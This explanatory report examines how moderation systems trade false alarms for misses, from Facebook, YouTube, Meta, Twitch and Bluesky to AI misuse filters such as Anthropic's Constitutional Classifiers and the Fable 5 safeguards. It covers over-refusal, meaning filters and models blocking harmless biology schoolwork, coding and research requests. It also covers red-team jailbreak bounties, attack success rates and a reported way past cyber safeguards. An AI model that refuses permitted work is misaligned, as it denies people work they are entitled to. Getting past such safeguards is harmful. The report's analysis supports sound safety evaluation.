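### Facebook's suicide-prevention classifier

Facebook used graded thresholds for suicide risk from 2017. When its classifier flagged a post as potentially concerning, Facebook made the option to report suicide or self-injury more prominent to friends who saw the post. When the classifier rated a post as very likely to express suicidal thoughts, Facebook sent it to reviewers even if nobody had reported it. Reviewers could offer the person support or, in urgent cases, contact emergency services.

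The classifier also looked at comments, since friends who write "Are you OK?" often know more about the person than the post reveals. Facebook's engineers explained in 2018 that it worked better when they trained it on harmless posts that people had reported as suicidal, rather than on ordinary harmless posts. The reported posts taught it to recognise jokes and exaggerations about wanting to die.

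In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the system had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. Facebook did not publish how many of them were in danger or how many at-risk people the system missed. In the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019, Barnett and Torous criticised this lack of transparency about what amounted to a public health programme.

### Guessing a user's age

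ChatGPT's age prediction is designed to mistake adults for minors more often than the reverse. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said that it would give users the under-18 version if it wasn't confident about their age, and that adults could prove their age to leave that version. It began introducing the system in January 2026.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 users are adults and 100 are teenagers. To keep the number of teenagers treated as adults down to three, the system treats 180 adults as teenagers. If 120 of those adults then prove their age, 60 remain in the wrong version. Being able to appeal makes each false positive less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold for treating someone as a teenager. But proving one's age takes time and means giving up some privacy.

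The guess about age also affects other thresholds. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager loses access to the practical information about weapons that it withholds from teenagers. The plan also allowed for contacting the police in rare cases when a teenager was in acute distress. At about the same time, OpenAI said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not report self-harm cases to the police, according to TGRT Haber's *ChatGPT ile konuşanlar dikkat! 'Bazı' konuşmalarınızı polise bildirdiğini itiraf etti*. The police might therefore have visited a distressed adult with a youthful writing style, even though OpenAI meant to spare adults such visits.

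### Warnings and suspensions

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a graded response to people who ask ChatGPT for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT suspenderá por 24 horas a quien busque material de abuso sexual* (2026).

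OpenAI's help page is less definite, mentioning suspensions only "in some cases" and giving no standard length, Business Today reports. Suspended users receive an email with a link to appeal, but appealing doesn't automatically restore access. A one-day suspension may well end before anyone decides the appeal. The appeal could still matter if it removes a mistaken violation from the user's record, because penalties increase with repeated violations.

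Repeated requests are stronger evidence than a single request, which might come from a misunderstanding. But they can mislead in the same way as similar photos in Apple's plan, because a researcher who studies child abuse, or a survivor writing about it, may set off the same false alarm every week. OpenAI gives such users some protection by conducting a separate review before it permanently closes an account.

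The warning also directs people to specialist support for changing their behaviour. According to Infobae, Frances Frost of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that advised OpenAI, said its helpline already often gets calls from people referred by AI chatbots. An offer of help does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, so it can have a much lower threshold than a suspension. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also see the warning, although they have no account to suspend. The measures don't yet cover voice mode, the desktop apps or business accounts.

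OpenAI's earlier rule had no such steps. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) stated that OpenAI bans any user who attempts to generate or upload such material and reports them to NCMEC. If that rule still applies, the new steps cover only requests that fall short of an attempt. OpenAI then needs another threshold to separate those requests from attempts, and a user's wording could determine whether OpenAI suspends them for a day or reports them to NCMEC.

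The law may also limit when an operator can use milder penalties. The British regulator Ofcom plans to make services ban users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. If Parliament approves, the duty should take effect from early 2027. An operator could then no longer respond to a confirmed upload with just a warning, but it would still have to decide how much evidence it needs to confirm one.

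## What happened when social platforms moved their thresholds?

Platforms have moved their thresholds in both directions. YouTube began removing videos on weaker evidence in spring 2020, and Meta began requiring stronger evidence in January 2025. Both companies published some of the results, but other things changed at the same time, so neither change was a controlled experiment. Outside researchers have also tested the filters on Twitch and Bluesky.

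### YouTube removes first

YouTube normally uses a cascade in which classifiers flag videos and people check them. In an ordinary quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When the pandemic kept most reviewers at home, the company could either limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, leaving more harmful videos up, or let the classifiers remove videos without a human check. It chose the second option and knowingly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. A score that had only sent a video to a reviewer could now be enough to remove it.

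The table compares the last quarter before the change took full effect with the first full quarter after it. The removal figures come from International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*, the appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, and the reinstatement figures from The Verge Today's *Youtube videos moderators filters human appeals*.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
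|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | roughly half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | over 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Removals of suspected extremism and of content that might harm children more than tripled. The overall increase looks smaller when compared with the same quarter of 2019. YouTube removed about 9 million videos in that quarter, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, so the 2020 total was 27% higher.

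The reinstated videos were about 1.4% of removals, up from roughly 0.7%. But creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the number of mistakes could be far higher. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube would have wrongly removed 5.7 million videos instead of 160,000. That estimate is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal.

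YouTube also gave creators less reason to appeal. Strikes can lead to the loss of a channel, and YouTube stopped issuing them for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that the videos broke the rules. This made each false positive less harmful, but it also made appeals a worse measure of mistakes. The comparison is even less exact because some of the reinstated videos came from appeals made in an earlier quarter.

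YouTube gave no estimate of how many harmful videos it caught that it would otherwise have missed. It later brought back human moderators, according to YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators*, which cites a Financial Times report that the automated systems had been over-zealous.

### Facebook removes less of the gravest content

Facebook also lost reviewers that spring, but it acted on less content in some of the most serious categories. In August 2020, it reported acting on about 900,000 pieces of suicide and self-harm content on Facebook in the second quarter, down from 1.7 million in the first. On Instagram, the number fell from 1.3 million to about 275,000, and action on child nudity and sexual exploitation roughly halved.

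The company explained that it relied heavily on people to judge such content. Reviewers' decisions also helped its software find identical or nearly identical copies, so each missing reviewer could lead to many fewer removals. Over the same period, Facebook went from acting on 9.6 million pieces of hate speech to 22.5 million, and that work depended more on automation.

Instagram's removals of suicide and self-harm content returned to about 1.3 million in the third quarter, as reviewers came back, which suggests that much of this content was still being posted when removals fell. The fall alone doesn't prove that misses rose, because people might have posted less harmful content.

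Losing reviewers can therefore increase false alarms if the operator removes flagged cases that nobody has time to read, or increase misses if it leaves them up. Facebook also couldn't calculate how common violent content was that quarter, because it needed reviewers for that too.

### Meta demands more confidence

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta's filters would focus on illegal and high-severity violations, and that Meta would act on other violations only after someone reported them, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta's New Content Moderation* quotes him as saying that Meta would "catch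 less bad stuff" but accidentally remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

The announcement followed political pressure as well as internal findings. *Meta says it’s moderating too harshly with more scrutiny coming* (The National News Desk, 2024) reports that Meta had admitted a month earlier that its error rates were too high. At the time, Meta faced accusations of bias against conservatives, and the Trump administration was preparing to take office. Meta was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes.

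Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Raising thresholds was only one cause. Meta also switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. The additional signals may have improved the detectors, but Meta did not say how much each measure contributed.

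Precision seems to have improved much less than the fall in mistakes might suggest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was still wrong. That error rate is within the range Meta had given for December 2024.

Suppose 15 of every 100 removals were mistakes before the change, and the number of mistakes fell by 75%, to about four. If one in ten removals after the change was a mistake, Meta would be making about 38 removals for every 100 it made before, and correct removals would have fallen from 85 to 34. This calculation mixes American and worldwide figures, and it assumes that Meta's 75% refers to the number of mistakes, not their share of removals. Still, the trade publication Social Media Today made the same point, that a company removing far less content will make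 fewer mistakes. It also reported a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying.

Even at 90% precision, there are many mistakes. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. The Facebook figure is about 400,000 a day. Meta's statement that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content is also true, because nearly all content is harmless and stays up.

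### What users saw afterwards

Meta estimates the prevalence of harmful content as a share of views, not of posts. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) put bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.08–0.09% of views, or eight to nine views in every 10,000. The figure was 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 and rose to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after Meta moved its thresholds, still no higher than in 2022. With that increase, somebody who looks at 300 posts a day would see about one more bullying post a month.

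Meta attributed that increase to a spike in sharing in March. The measured prevalence of bullying rose again in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta attributed this largely to better training and procedures for reviewers, which affect how they label the samples. Meta reported that prevalence stayed broadly consistent in the first half of 2026, with some exceptions that did not include bullying.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook increased much more:

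| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | increased | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewer training and procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

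The last two explanations come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Measured prevalence tripled in 18 months, but we can't attribute the whole increase to higher thresholds. Before the policy changed, better training had already raised the measured figure once, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). Meta also planned to use AI to help measure prevalence in its reports after March 2026, which may make the latest figures less comparable with earlier ones.

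The second quarter of 2025 gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off, because Meta itself blamed the increase on its efforts to reduce mistakes. Its response included better enforcement guidance. The later fall, after Meta adjusted its detection technology, also suggests that enforcement affects how much violent content people see.

Better detectors can avoid some of the trade-off. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to close gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, and the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Overall precision on Facebook did not fall, going from more than 90% in late 2025 to about 91%. An operator that only lowered its threshold would expect precision to fall, but the evidence isn't conclusive because the precision figure covers all violations, not just nudity.

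These figures are all poor measures of catastrophic misses. A death threat read only by its target adds one view to the total, the same as a mild insult read by one person. Meta also kept searching proactively for the gravest content. Its reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth. The rise might reflect more abuse or better detection, but it doesn't suggest that Meta had stopped looking.

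### Was the change worth it?

People who worry mainly about wrongful removals can point to the large fall in mistakes and the small rise in bullying. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, initially welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would loosen restrictions for everyone, not only for popular American political topics.

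The critics' strongest evidence is that violent content rose and enforcement fell. Social Media Today noted that Meta took less action on bullying, hateful content and dangerous organisations in the second quarter of 2025. At least part of the decline may have had another cause, since Meta had said that a bug caused an earlier fall in its action against organised hate on Facebook.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta could halt enforcement in "97% of key areas", including hate speech, bullying and incitement to violence. That figure describes what the new policy allowed, not a measured drop in enforcement. The prevalence of bullying has risen far less than one would expect if enforcement had almost stopped.

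The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company in April 2025 for announcing the changes hastily and for not publishing any assessment of how they might affect human rights. It also asked Meta to examine whether reducing automated detection would do more harm in some countries than in others, especially those in armed conflict. Meta can't determine this from a worldwide average, because a sharp rise in incitement in one small country would hardly change it.

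Waiting for reports also shifts work to users. It works well for insults between people who know each other, because a victim can recognise a cruel private reference that a classifier would miss. It works poorly in a group whose members all approve of the content.

### Testing Twitch from outside

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) used planted cases to test AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch, without the company's help. Streamers can set AutoMod's strength on a five-step scale from no filtering to maximum. The researchers opened private channels, sent more than 107,000 messages from four collections of hateful and harmless text, and recorded which ones AutoMod blocked at the maximum setting.

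| Source of messages | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Social media posts (SBIC) | 19% | 9% |
| Messages written to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 41% | 41% |
| Machine-written implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit hate from Twitter (IHC) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On the messages written to fool classifiers, AutoMod did no better than flagging at random. Across all four collections, its error rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.2 under the bell-curve model.

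Changing the setting made little difference to recall. AutoMod caught 5.3% of the implicitly hateful messages from Twitter at the weakest active setting, 6.3% at the middle one and 6.4% at maximum. To test harmless messages, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements around 20 sensitive phrases. One said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at the middle setting and 98.5% at maximum.

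In these tests, a streamer who moved from the middle setting to the maximum would catch about one more hateful message in 900 and block nine more harmless statements in every 100. The two results come from different sets of messages, and the researchers chose the harmless phrases because they were sensitive, so the increase in blocking would be much smaller in ordinary conversation. But the results show that when a detector relies on the wrong evidence, a stricter setting can add many false alarms while catching little more hate.

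AutoMod seems to rely mainly on slurs. When the researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them. Its recall fell from 100% to 4% when they replaced some letters of sensitive words with asterisks. Lowering the threshold does little to catch hateful messages in which the detector finds nothing suspicious.

Shukla and colleagues tested only English messages, mostly one at a time, and judged AutoMod by the labels in the four collections. Some of those labels may not match Twitch's rules. Human moderators can also remove messages that AutoMod lets through, so the platform's overall miss rate may be lower than the rate measured for AutoMod.

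### Near misses and missing rules at Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes the labels its moderation service attaches to posts. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) used these labels in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* to study false alarms and missed cases. They judged 1,000 labelled posts to estimate precision and 1,000 random posts to estimate recall.

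The researchers agreed that 83.7% of the labelled posts were harmful. Precision ranged from 100% for pornography to 51% for rudeness, with threats at 89%. The low figure for rudeness may be partly because the researchers judged replies without seeing the rest of the conversation. The sample contained nearly equal numbers of posts from each category, although pornography accounts for about 69% of all the labels they collected. Weighting the results by how often Bluesky uses each label gives a precision of about 95%.

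The researchers judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of those 27, a recall of 22%. Because so few posts were harmful, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 41%. Bluesky had labelled none of the 973 harmless posts, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate was probably below 0.3%.

All six posts that Bluesky caught were in categories it labels mostly automatically. It caught none of the 17 harmful posts in categories that depend more on human reviewers, who usually look only at what users report. Those reviewers can also be slow. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for a pornography label but nearly 11 days for a threat label. A threat labelled after 11 days counts as caught in these statistics, but the label would come too late to help stop an attack planned for the week of the post.

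To find out why the automated system missed posts, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled posts with images and searched 40 million others for the closest unlabelled match to each. They ran the matches through Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses, and then applied Bluesky's published rules for turning Hive's scores into labels. The rules flagged 47, and the researchers judged 36 of the remaining 289 to be harmful.

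In 22 of these 36 cases, Hive had detected something relevant, but its score was below Bluesky's threshold. The published rules require a score of 0.96 for self-harm and 0.90 for sexual activity. Singh and colleagues call these cases close misses, but the term covers any score from 0.55 upwards. The typical shortfall was 0.07 or 0.08 for underwear and 0.21 for self-harm. To catch a typical missed self-harm image, Bluesky would have to lower its threshold from 0.96 to about 0.75. The study doesn't show how many harmless images it would then flag, such as photographs of old scars or body art.

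The other 14 posts scored at least 0.80 in categories for which Bluesky had no rule. Hive returns scores for 128 categories, and the published rules use only 16. Many of the 14 posts were merely suggestive, so Bluesky may have decided they didn't need a label. To label them, Bluesky would have to write a new rule, because no change to its existing thresholds would catch them.

The published rules date from 2024, and Bluesky may have changed them since. But they matched its decisions on 311 of the 336 labelled posts (93%), so they are probably still close to the rules it uses.

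### Why the figures don't make a curve

The rate at which platforms trade false alarms for misses depends on the cases near the threshold. Raising a threshold slightly can remove many false alarms and add few misses if most cases just above it are harmless, but it adds many misses if most of them are harmful. To predict this rate, an operator needs the detector's ROC curve, measured on a single set of cases.

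Meta's figures can't provide even one point on that curve, because Meta counts mistakes in posts but estimates misses in views. If it left up one violent video that a million people watched and 1,000 others that nobody watched, prevalence would reflect only the first, but all 1,001 would count as misses when calculating recall.

Changing the rules can also change which decisions count as errors, even if the threshold stays the same. Meta loosened its rules on hate speech worldwide in January 2025. A post that only the old rules banned no longer counts as a miss, so a fall in the measured prevalence of hate speech could mean that users saw less of it or only that Meta's definition had narrowed.

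According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company also checks its own work by having people relabel a sample of removed content, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. This can catch careless mistakes, but not cases where all the reviewers misread a rule in the same way. The resulting measure also leaves out some enforcement actions.

Appeals are an even weaker guide. Appeals and reinstatements both fell at Meta in early 2025, which could mean that it made fewer mistakes or only that it removed less content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes that users can't appeal in cases of extreme safety concerns, and that the company restores some content without an appeal. The number of successful appeals can therefore leave out some of the most serious accusations.

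Shukla and colleagues came closest to plotting recall against false alarms, because they could change AutoMod's setting themselves. But they reported recall at all five settings for only one collection of messages, and they tested the sensitive but harmless statements at only two settings. Running ordinary harmless chat through all five would have shown how many more false alarms came with each gain in recall.

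## How do error rates shift in the filters that guard AI models?

The filters that guard AI models look for requests that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI companies can pay testers to attack a filter and also run it on ordinary traffic, so their figures come closer to showing both one detector's false alarm rate and its miss rate than social platforms' figures do.

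Most people who ask about these subjects are students, clinicians, researchers or security staff. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A pharmacology student and a poisoner could ask a chatbot almost the same question about the venom.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

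*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter built at Anthropic. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the model's answer as it appears. After every token (a word or part of one), the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

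The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from them.

Anthropic designed the first version of its filter to miss as little as possible, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past it. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes a model answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. None of the testers' 113 reports showed the model answering all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

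A later version of the filter seems to have reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. On a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model that relied only on its training, and 0.5% succeeded against the first filter. Even fewer succeeded against the improved filter, which refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through. But the testers had aimed their attacks at the first version, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement.

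The improvement came partly from a longer list of permitted subjects. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and more training data generally raised recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so the ROC curve itself improved.

They built another version for chemical weapons only and tested it on kinds of automated attacks that weren't in its training data. It raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to 95% but needed 23.7% more computing. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 ordinary conversations sampled, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

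To set the thresholds for this version, the researchers limited how much the false alarm rate could rise and chose the settings with the highest recall within those limits. They allowed a rise of at most 0.5 points on long conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, they allowed 5 points, ten times as much.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

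In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the successor as a cascade. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the question and answer together, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

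In December 2025, Anthropic tested this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of every million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 500 (0.05%) for refusal. Some of those 500 may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a first layer that takes little compute to a 2001 system for finding objects in images. The second stage helps most when it doesn't repeat the first stage's mistakes, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the classifier erred more independently than two classifiers did. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Anthropic also uses a probe followed by a classifier to detect cyber misuse of Claude Opus 5.

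The researchers compared four designs. They counted a serious failure when a tester's technique got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious failures found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design, separate filters for request and answer | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
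| One filter that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The two-stage cascade had about half the old design's failure rate and half its refusals, which again suggests a better detector. It is less clear whether the detector improved in the final version, because failures fell while refusals rose, and a lower threshold would have the same effect.

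The failure counts are also very small. If the final system and the old one were equally easy to defeat, a gap this large in the final system's favour would still turn up by chance about one time in seven. The bounties and some of the questions changed between tests as well. The drop in the amount of computing required is much more certain.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the comparison overstates the gain from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop must have come from something else, such as different thresholds or training data. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries.

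### A launch with a safety margin

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model it believed could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It decided that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was no longer enough, so it launched the model with almost all biology blocked. It estimated that waiting for better filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

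Anthropic deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that it knows are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and states that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. The company's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* warns developers that the safeguards are "tuned first for robustness" and that ordinary technical work sometimes triggers them.

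Anthropic reported in its launch post that more than 95% of sessions involved no filter intervention. But the rate may vary with a user's work, so a biologist might set off the filter every day and a novelist never. In an outside test published under the name seconds0, Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions, or 36%. It blocked none of the questions on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, 73% of those on virology, and all of those on high-school biology. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

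The test measured the filter at one point in time, and the overall figure depended on which subjects were chosen. Still, a filter that blocks schoolwork more often than virology is probably reacting to the topic rather than the danger.

Users quickly complained, and The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports. One user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé, and another asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for non-research laboratories. Users had accused Anthropic of over-blocking before, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), and the company conceded at launch that the new filters might stop some benign requests at first.

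Anthropic's first adjustment to Fable 5's cyber safeguards made them stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

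Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which several less capable models could also do. If so, Anthropic accepted more false alarms to stop something that was hardly dangerous. A miss can seriously harm an operator even when it harms nobody else, and an operator that takes this into account will set a lower threshold than the danger to the public would justify.

### Fewer interventions, or fewer mistakes?

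In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology filter. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related interventions in its tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or learn biology. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (research that could serve good or bad ends), but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate. Without one, we can't tell how much of the drop came from better detection and how much from letting more through.

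Anthropic defines a false positive as an intervention on content that the classifier isn't meant to cover, a definition that also leaves out some of the people with the most reason to complain. The filter is meant to cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, so blocking a vaccine researcher's question on these subjects counts as a correct detection. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

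The next model, Fable 5.1, came with looser cyber filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the new filters block 60% fewer false positives, and elsewhere tells users of the company's coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because an intervention can be correct. Part of the drop also came from a rule change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, which the filters on Fable 5 had blocked. It is still not allowed to write the code to exploit them.

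A more capable model can offset the benefit of a better filter, because a miss then does more harm. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's cyber skills had improved, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5.

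*Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card by the blogger thezvi, shows how much lighter Opus 5's filters are. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the safety classifiers were triggered in 5% of cases, down from 42%, apparently for Fable 5. The filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered there. Thezvi considers the drop a great trade for anyone who can accept 99% instead of 100%, presumably meaning the share of harmful requests blocked. That rate may be acceptable for ordinary hacking, but it is much harder to accept when the risk is a pandemic, especially since a determined attacker can try more than once.

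### Answering with a weaker model

When Fable 5's filter flags a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable Claude Opus model and tells the user. If the filter wrongly flags a doctor's request, the doctor still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This justifies a lower threshold for flagging than an outright refusal would. Customers who build their own software on Fable 5 must set up this fallback themselves.

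Fallback also makes a correct detection less useful. A request for help with a weapon goes to a second model, so safety depends on that model's own safeguards and on how much less it knows. At launch, biology requests went to Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Opus 5. A better fallback model helps biologists, but it narrows the gap in ability that is meant to hinder attackers. Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, have their own filters. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a narrow set of riskier requests to either model goes to a weaker model or gets no answer.

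Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much performance harmless users lose because of the filters, even with fallback. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Some of the gap may be due to chance.

### Looser limits for people the company has checked

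A request to test a network's defences is much less likely to come from a criminal if the sender is a security firm the company has vetted, so the company can require stronger signs of harm before it intervenes.

Anthropic runs one verification programme for life scientists and another for people who defend computer systems. In June it expected some biomedical researchers to gain access within weeks, and by September it had enrolled its first participants. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of American organisations.

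Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version handles defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, and that trusted users in a programme called Daybreak will eventually be able to do more. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers selected institutions a less restricted service.

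Operators can also lower the threshold for people they distrust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic considers "trust signals" from a user's account when deciding what to block on its Opus models. If a user was flagged by mistake, such a policy makes further false alarms about that user more likely.

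Vetting favours people who belong to recognised institutions. A student or a doctor at a small clinic may be just as harmless as a drug company's employee but less able to prove it. People also have to apply before they need the access. thezvi was baffled that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had apparently tried to use the ordinary commercial version of Claude to respond to a serious break-in in July 2026. The company could have applied for an exemption from the cyber filters. Looser limits also make vetting mistakes more dangerous, since the filters will stop less of what a malicious insider asks for.

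### Do safer models still refuse more harmless requests?

Models also refuse requests on their own, without a filter. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024), the source of the harmless prompts that Anthropic used to set its thresholds, compared how often more than 20 models refused harmless prompts with how often they refused toxic ones. Models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One would expect this if the models were about equally good at telling harmless prompts from toxic ones but had different thresholds.

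The correlation isn't inevitable. *FalseReject* (2025) tested 29 models and found that needless refusals were still a problem, but it reported that training on its examples greatly reduced them without making models less safe overall.

Results for newer models are mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of harmful test requests properly, but it refused 0.23% of harmless ones, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to the review *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI claims that Astra handled difficult requests from real use and from testers, both harmful and harmless, better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its safety overview gives no figures and refers readers to the full system card.

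Tests of the model alone can miss most of the false alarms that users experience. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of needless refusal by the model itself, yet Fable 5's filters blocked almost all biology at launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also lists several layers: the model's trained refusals, separate classifiers, and later checks for abuse. A benchmark would have to send its prompts through the whole system to measure what a nurse or a security engineer encounters.

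### What the tests leave out

The filters' recall against real attackers is unknown. The harmful requests in these tests come from paid testers and automated attacks, Anthropic chooses the questions, and language models grade the answers. Amateurs may be easier to stop than professional testers, but a state weapons programme has more time and expertise than any tester.

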